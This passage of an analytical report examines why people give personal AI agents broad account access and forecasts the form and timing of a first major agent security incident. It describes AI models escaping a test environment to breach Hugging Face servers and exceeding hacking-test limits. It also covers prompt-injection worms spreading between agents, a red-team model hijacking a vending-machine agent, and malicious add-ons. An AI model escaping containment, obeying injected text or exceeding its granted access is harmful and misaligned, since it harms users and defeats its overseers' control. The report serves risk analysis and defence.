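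Some adopters also had something to gain from going first. Influencers attracted viewers by demonstrating OpenClaw, and Robb reviews technology for a living. But people who publicise their agents are bound to be overrepresented in the evidence. None of the research on agents measures whether a wish for status affects how much access people grant.

The size of the market also counts against this explanation. Muse became the top free iPhone app in the United States, and hundreds of thousands of people use Claude Code, many of whom turned off prompts when no one was watching. The Virginia Tech students had the technical background of typical early adopters, yet only 6 percent of the 64 in the initial survey preferred to delegate fully. If early adopters' unusual tastes explain broad access, Muse users who joined in 2027 should grant noticeably less access than those who joined in its first month.

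### The adopters' case

Many adopters take less risk than the warnings imply. Some run OpenClaw on a rented server that holds none of their files, and others let it draft messages but not send them. Anthropic studied almost a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. It estimated that 80 percent of the actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 0.8 percent were irreversible.

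A model made those estimates, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions. A personal agent that sends email would take irreversible actions more often. Even at 0.8 percent, an agent that took 50 actions a day would take about 146 irreversible actions a year. Most would be harmless, like most emails.

Adopters can also point out that few of them are known to have suffered a serious loss. The best-known cases involve Yue's deleted emails and Robb's home address, not an emptied bank account. Experts have predicted worse for years, and anyone who waited until they were satisfied would have missed a year of useful help.

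That record is encouraging, but Muse has been available for only about three months. If its users faced a 2 percent yearly risk, about 0.5 percent would have suffered a loss by now. Someone who knew 20 users would have only about a 10 percent chance of knowing a victim, even if every victim noticed the loss and talked about it. The lack of known losses is therefore evidence against a very high risk, but not against the 2 percent in the private sum.

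The adopters' case is strongest for people who limit an agent's access, because they get much of the benefit while exposing less of their own and other people's information. It is weaker for those who connect everything, because they rely on the same short track record and have much more to lose.

### How the explanations rank

| Rank | Explanation | Support | What it explains best |
|---|---|---|---|
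| 1 | Private benefit outweighs private risk | Strong, though nobody knows the real risk | Why informed people connect accounts and keep them connected |
| 2 | Approval prompts wear people down | Strong for coding agents | Why people stop checking what an agent does |
| 3 | Default settings and setup screens decide | Strong for older technologies, mixed for agents | Which protections ordinary users have |
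| 4 | Users do not understand the access | Moderate | Why an agent's use of a permission surprises people |
| 5 | The cost falls on others | Weak as a motive | Why access can be too broad for society |
| 6 | Early adopters are unusual | Weak, and untested for status | Who goes first |
| 7 | Protection invites more access | Weak, with no direct test on agents | Why safeguards may help less than expected |

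Private benefit ranks first among the explanations because it accounts for the behavior that is hardest to explain, that of people who know the danger and grant access anyway. Its effect is hard to distinguish from that of repeated prompts, because either would lead people to grant more access as they use an agent more.

Researchers could use requests for unneeded access to test whether people grant access because they weigh benefits against risks or because repeated prompts wear them down. Suppose an agent sorting email asks to see the user's health records. Researchers could randomly make this the 5th or the 100th prompt a person sees. Someone weighing benefits against risks should refuse in both cases, while someone worn down by prompts should refuse less often at the 100th prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) already uses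 a simulated agent that goes beyond its user's request, so researchers could run such a test without putting anyone's real records at risk.

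## The likely shape of the first major incidents

Most people who connect an agent to their accounts have not suffered a loss, so they have little reason to reduce its access. A large public incident could change that. Who had to act would depend on the kind of incident, because users can delete a bad add-on but only a provider can secure its own servers.

### What counts as major

People can only check a forecast if they agree beforehand on what would make it true. A major incident is one that meets both of these conditions:

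1. It exposes, damages or lets someone misuse the accounts of at least 100,000 people, or it causes direct losses of at least $100 million.
2. It could not have happened as it did without access that users had granted to personal agents.

The first condition counts people because counting agents would be misleading, as Moltbook's 1.5 million agents had only about 17,000 owners. Direct losses are stolen money and the cost of repairs, not lost working time. The second condition covers the theft of an agent's tokens because those tokens exist only if users connect their accounts. It excludes cases where criminals use AI to break into an ordinary company.

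These thresholds are stricter than the standard for the earlier episodes. The Morris worm would not meet them, because it infected a few thousand machines and cost $10 million at most. Melissa reached enough computers, but the $80 million in damage cited in its creator's plea agreement would fall short.

### Near misses in 2026

None of the best-known cases of 2026 meets both conditions, but those cases would not include a theft that nobody has noticed or traced to an agent.

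The most serious candidate for a first major incident is the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several of OpenAI's models, chiefly one built only for internal research, escaped from an isolated test environment during a test of hacking skills and went online to look for answers. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the intrusion involved about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days.

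The breach fails the second condition because no user had given these models access to anything, so a more cautious user could not have prevented it. OpenAI was testing the models with weaker safeguards than its products have. They got into Hugging Face with login credentials that were publicly visible online, then exploited unknown software flaws. The breach also seems to fail the first condition, since OpenAI reports that its customers' data was unaffected and that Hugging Face lost only a small amount of data.

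OpenAI said one of its models caused a breach at Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Philip Torr of the University of Oxford blamed misspecified goals and said the model was doing what it had been optimised to do (Scientific American, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*).

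The case is still relevant to personal agents. The models left messages for one another and did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. Discovery was slow. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the activity in late May, but the alert that exposed the full problem came on 19 July, nine days after the models found the credentials and three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. A person with one agent and no security staff could take much longer to notice a problem.

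Two other reports fail as examples for similar reasons. OpenAI disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had identified 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of a hacking test in simulated networks, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an investigation by Spain's data protection agency into an agent that allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. The agent appears to have been the intruder's tool, not one given access by the people whose data it reached.

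The known cases that do meet the second condition are tiny. Summer Yue's deleted emails and Matt Robb's home address each involved one user.

### What the earlier episodes suggest about timing

Worms, macro viruses and default passwords all caused major incidents after public warnings. The three worms have separate rows because each relied on different weaknesses.

| Weakness | First public warning | Wide adoption | First major incident | Safer default setting | Time from incident to default |
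|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable passwords and trusted logins (Morris worm) | 1979 and 1987 | By 1987 | 2 November 1988 | Protected password files by 2003; none for trusted logins | Up to 15 years for passwords |
| Microsoft's web server (Code Red) | 18 June 2001 | Before the warning | 19 July 2001 | April 2003 | 21 months |
| Microsoft's database software (Slammer) | July 2002 | Before the warning | 25 January 2003 | August 2004 | 19 months |
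| Office macros | December 1994 | By 1997 | 26 March 1999 | 27 July 2022 | 23 years |
| Default passwords on devices | By October 2009 | By 2010 for routers | 21 October 2016 | 29 April 2024 | 7½ years |
| Personal agents | 2022 | Autumn 2026 at the earliest | None known | Partial, in some products | Unknown |

Macros took a little over four years to go from the first warning to a major incident, and default passwords took seven. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described hidden instructions in emails and web pages. The same delays from that date would put the first major agent incident between May 2027 and early 2030. Measured from wide adoption instead, the delays were about two years for macros and about six for default passwords, which would mean late 2028 to 2032 for agents. The method is rough, since the same two cases give such different dates.

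Microsoft changed its products after the worms and, much later, for macros, and governments acted on default passwords. Users' caution did not end any of these episodes. Meta and OpenAI could act faster than Microsoft or the governments did, because they run their agents on their own computers and can change a setting for everyone at once. OpenClaw's developers have less control, since each user has to install the new version. But a company that can act quickly may not do so, as Microsoft could have blocked macros years earlier and chose not to.

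Three hand-picked cases can't show how likely an incident is, since people remember the warnings that came true. Even if the three technologies had been chosen at random, a major incident in all three would be consistent with a true rate as low as 37 percent (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The cases are better evidence that safer defaults can take years to arrive after an incident than that an incident will happen.

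### Can text spread from one agent to another?

The fastest-moving incident would probably be a worm made of text, and researchers have been demonstrating parts of one since 2023. Schneier's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* discusses Morris II, a 2024 demonstration that its creators called the first worm aimed at systems built on generative AI.

In July 2026 the problem turned up in ordinary office software. *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) describes Håkon Måløy's discovery that hidden instructions in one Word document could end up in other documents people wrote with the help of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The instructions could then keep spreading without the original file. The Concept macro virus had spread between Word documents 31 years earlier.

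OpenAI disclosed a similar finding on 25 September. According to Cross, a model called GPT-Red, which OpenAI trains to attack its other models, had found the problem on 27 June. In simulations, agents copied a prompt injection into their own emails, files or code comments. Some also did damage, such as deleting a folder of reports. OpenAI's examples show a single agent copying the text, but don't show it spreading from one agent to the next. The company saw no effects outside its simulations.

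The models that failed were GPT-5.5 and research versions of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its models against this kind of attack and expects later ones to resist it better. The article says such training could teach models to hide the behaviour, but offers no evidence that it has.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested longer chains. The researchers came from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and EPFL, a Swiss university. In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project, and one started with instructions to spread an idea, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. In the other, agents closely resembling OpenClaw briefly exchanged messages in pairs. Before meeting its next partner, each agent lost its memory of the conversation, except for what it had saved in files.

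Ideas spread in both experiments, though they often became milder as each agent put them into its own words. Texts that told agents to do something lasted better. The researchers tried four, with instructions ranging from promoting a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files, and all four kept spreading from agent to agent. Infected agents passed the text on in about half of their encounters.

Susceptibility varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the text from its own instructions and warned the other agent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually refused to take part. However, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, so capability doesn't guarantee resistance. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. A text meant to steal passwords, which is closer to what a major incident would need, failed completely on Haiku but had some success on Gemini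 3 Flash.

### What stopped the spread

When the researchers added a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading text to an agent's instructions, infections fell to nearly zero. Agents with the warning also often persuaded infected agents to delete the text. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) adds that the researchers developed more than 150 further versions of the text to try to overcome the warning, and none spread to more than one additional agent.

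Agents with work to do were harder to infect, mostly because a previously infected agent focused on its project and failed to pass the text on. Agents were also more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network. In a private copy of Moltbook, the methods that had worked between pairs of agents failed, and only a version that relied partly on ordinary malicious software had moderate success. The researchers also examined posts from the real Moltbook and found several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread.

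Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited". Their result is encouraging because a provider could take an afternoon to add such a warning to every agent it runs, whereas administrators facing Slammer had to patch machines one at a time. But the researchers tested those 150 versions on only one model, Haiku, and a skilled attacker might find something their automated search missed. It is also unclear how many products include such a warning.

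### How much a low failure rate helps

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That figure doesn't cover indirect injections, which are hidden in emails and web pages. OpenAI says only that its latest model was more than 97 percent accurate on several tests of indirect injections, so the failure rate could be close to 3 percent.

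A text with a chance *p* of infecting each agent it reaches tends to keep spreading when infected agents contact more than 1/*p* others, according to a rule from Papadopoulos and colleagues. The table applies this rule and also shows how many agents a single mass mailing could mislead.

| Chance of success with each agent | Where the figure comes from | Agents misled per million reached | Contacts needed for continued spread |
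|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Chains of paired agents | 500,000 | More than 2 |
| 3% | Upper limit for several indirect tests | 30,000 | More than 33 |
| 0.05% | Direct injections by GPT-Red | 500 | More than 2,000 |

The lower two rows probably overstate the danger of a worm, since an agent can obey one harmful instruction without copying it to anyone.

Adoption affects how far an infection spreads as much as the model does. Suppose each user has 300 contacts, and a tenth of them have agents that read and answer email. An infected agent could then reach 30 others. At a 3 percent success rate, R (the average number of new infections each infection causes) would be 0.9, and a single infection would lead to about ten in total. If the share of contacts with agents doubled, R would rise to 1.8 and the outbreak would grow, even though the models were no more vulnerable.

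It could also grow quickly. If R were 2 and agents checked for messages every 15 minutes, one infection could become more than 100,000 in about four hours unless someone intervened.

The 0.05 percent rate may not hold against other attackers, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red itself. In one test against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. It then got an agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, but others could build something similar.

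### Miessler's forecast

Security writer Daniel Miessler suggests in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (18 August 2026) that a worm could be one form of "the first big AI hack". In this scenario, freely available models match GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 by late 2026 or early 2027. Attackers have already spent months or years collecting addresses and are waiting for enough people to connect agents to their email and messages.

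Miessler describes two ways this could happen. Huge amounts of private data could leak at once, sending people rushing to change their passwords. Or attackers could quietly use a smaller number of stolen credentials, and victims would take far longer to find out.

Part of this forecast is coming true, since Muse and Dots have made it much easier to connect an inbox. The claim about waiting attackers is harder to judge, because until they act, things would be just as calm if they didn't exist. Miessler gives no probability and allows that the forecast may be wrong.

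Miessler also sees a contest between defences and increasingly capable open models, and doesn't "like the odds". OpenAI's results suggest that defenders can use the same capability to train their own models, but this training mainly protects people who use the latest models. OpenClaw users choose their own model, and many have complained about cost, so some will run cheaper models that resist attacks less well.

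Page (2026) notes in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that not all experts see AI worms as a reason to panic. Page reports on a cheap prototype that spreads between devices without human guidance, using AI to make decisions that human hackers normally make. It can spread even if victims haven't connected an agent to anything, so an outbreak would not meet the definition of a major agent incident.

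### Five possible forms

A worm is one of five plausible forms. The probabilities below are the author's judgement. Each is the chance that an incident of that form meets both conditions and becomes public by 31 December 2027.

| Form | What has to be in place | Speed | First visible sign | Who pays | Probability (author's judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach at one agent provider | Many users' tokens or private notes in one company's systems | Hours to copy, possibly weeks to discover | The provider disconnects everyone's accounts | Users, their contacts and the provider | 12% |
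| The same mistake by many agents at once | Many agents on the same model, acting without approval | Minutes to days | A wave of nearly identical complaints | Users first, then perhaps the provider | 7% |
| Theft through a popular add-on | A widely installed add-on and broad standing access | Days to weeks | A security company's report, or victims with the same add-on | Mostly users | 6% |
| Text that copies itself between agents | Enough susceptible agents that can read and send messages | Hours to days | Odd, similar messages from many people's accounts | Users and their contacts | 4% |
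| Quiet misuse of stolen credentials | Tokens or passwords taken from agents, still valid | Months | Unexplained logins or payments | Users, employers and banks | 4% |

A breach at a provider ranks first because it needs no new kind of attack. Hackers have long targeted companies that store personal data, and an agent provider also holds credentials for its users' other accounts. Suppose ten providers each serve more than 100,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious breach by the end of 2027. The chance of at least one breach is then 9.6 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A young company's risk may well exceed 1 percent, as Moltbook's did when it left its database open in its first week.

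Established companies make mistakes too. Cross reports that security researchers at Zenity Labs found three flaws in Agentforce, Salesforce's system of business agents, that could have let outsiders steal customer records without anyone clicking on anything. Salesforce had fixed all three by 19 August, before Zenity Labs published them. A provider that discovers a breach can cancel every token at once, which stops further misuse but doesn't recover what the thieves have already copied.

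Many agents could make the same mistake without any attacker. *Agent AI Security* (The Korea Daily, 2026) reports a warning from Google that assistants like Muse can leak sensitive personal information without any hacking. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that exposed live passwords after repeatedly reading entire configuration files across ten sessions. Robb's unwanted visitor was another such failure, limited to one household.

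Suppose a million agents each have a 0.1 percent chance of a serious error in a year. If the errors are independent, about 1,000 users suffer one, spread across the year. If every agent has the same hidden flaw, with a 0.1 percent chance of being triggered that year, the average is still 1,000, but usually no one is affected and, rarely, all million users are. Real agents fall between these cases because they share a model but do different work. The estimate is only 7 percent because a provider can release changes to a few users first, and because many errors are reversible.

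Theft through an add-on has the clearest precedent. Criminals published hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw in early 2026. But nobody has shown that any of these reached 100,000 people, and popular add-ons attract more scrutiny. The $100 million threshold may be easier to reach, because some of the add-ons stole cryptocurrency wallet data and victims can rarely reverse a cryptocurrency payment.

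Self-copying text gets a lower estimate despite the large amount of research on it. It has to work on enough different models, survive many copies and do serious harm before a provider notices. The newest models resist it better, and a short warning appears to help a lot. But rising adoption could push R above 1 even if the attack doesn't improve, so the estimate isn't lower.

Quiet misuse may be more likely to happen than its place in the table suggests. The author estimates a 10 percent chance that it reaches one of the thresholds by the end of 2027, but only a 4 percent chance that investigators also trace it to agents and say so publicly by then. Losses would reach $100 million if 5,000 victims lost $20,000 each. Those losses could be spread over many banks and months, and a victim who notices missing money may blame an old password or a fake website before suspecting the agent.

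If the five forms were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 29 percent. Wider use of agents would make all five more likely together, and this correlation lowers the combined figure slightly. The possibility of a sixth kind of incident raises it. The overall estimate is about 30 percent, which is again the author's judgement.

Laplace's rule of succession, a cruder method, gives a lower number. It estimates the chance of an event in the coming year, after *n* years without one, as 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). Four years without a major agent incident, from 2023 to 2026, would give 17 percent. A higher figure makes sense because the rule treats 2027 like 2023, when few people had an agent to connect. But Willison has repeatedly forecast a headline-making attack and has been wrong so far, which is a good reason not to go much higher.

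### Signs that would change the estimates

| Form | Would raise the estimate | Would lower the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Breach at one provider | A smaller breach that exposes working tokens; rapid growth at companies with little security staff | Tokens that expire quickly; encryption that keeps even the provider out |
| The same mistake by many agents | One update that causes similar errors for thousands of users; fewer approvals for irreversible actions | Gradual releases; a reliable way to undo what an agent has done |
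| Theft through an add-on | A malicious add-on with tens of thousands of confirmed installations | Add-ons that receive only the access they need; independent checks before publication |
| Self-copying text | Any confirmed chain of infections outside a laboratory, even among a few hundred agents | Warnings in most products; low failure rates in outside tests that use new indirect injections |
| Quiet misuse | Police or banks tracing a group of thefts to agents' credentials | Account providers that label an agent's logins and let users review them |

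Meta has promised a version of Muse with a key that only the user holds, which would test the first row. The more people chose it, the less user data a breach of Meta's servers would expose.

Researchers have already shown that text can copy itself, so the first confirmed chain of infections in ordinary use would matter more than another laboratory demonstration. A few hundred infections would justify raising the 4 percent estimate to perhaps 15 percent, since they would show that the text could get past real products' defences.

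Reports of smaller incidents will be harder to interpret because their number will partly reflect how many people are looking for them, as with OpenClaw's security advisories. A better measure would be losses per 100,000 people who have connected an account, which only the providers can calculate.
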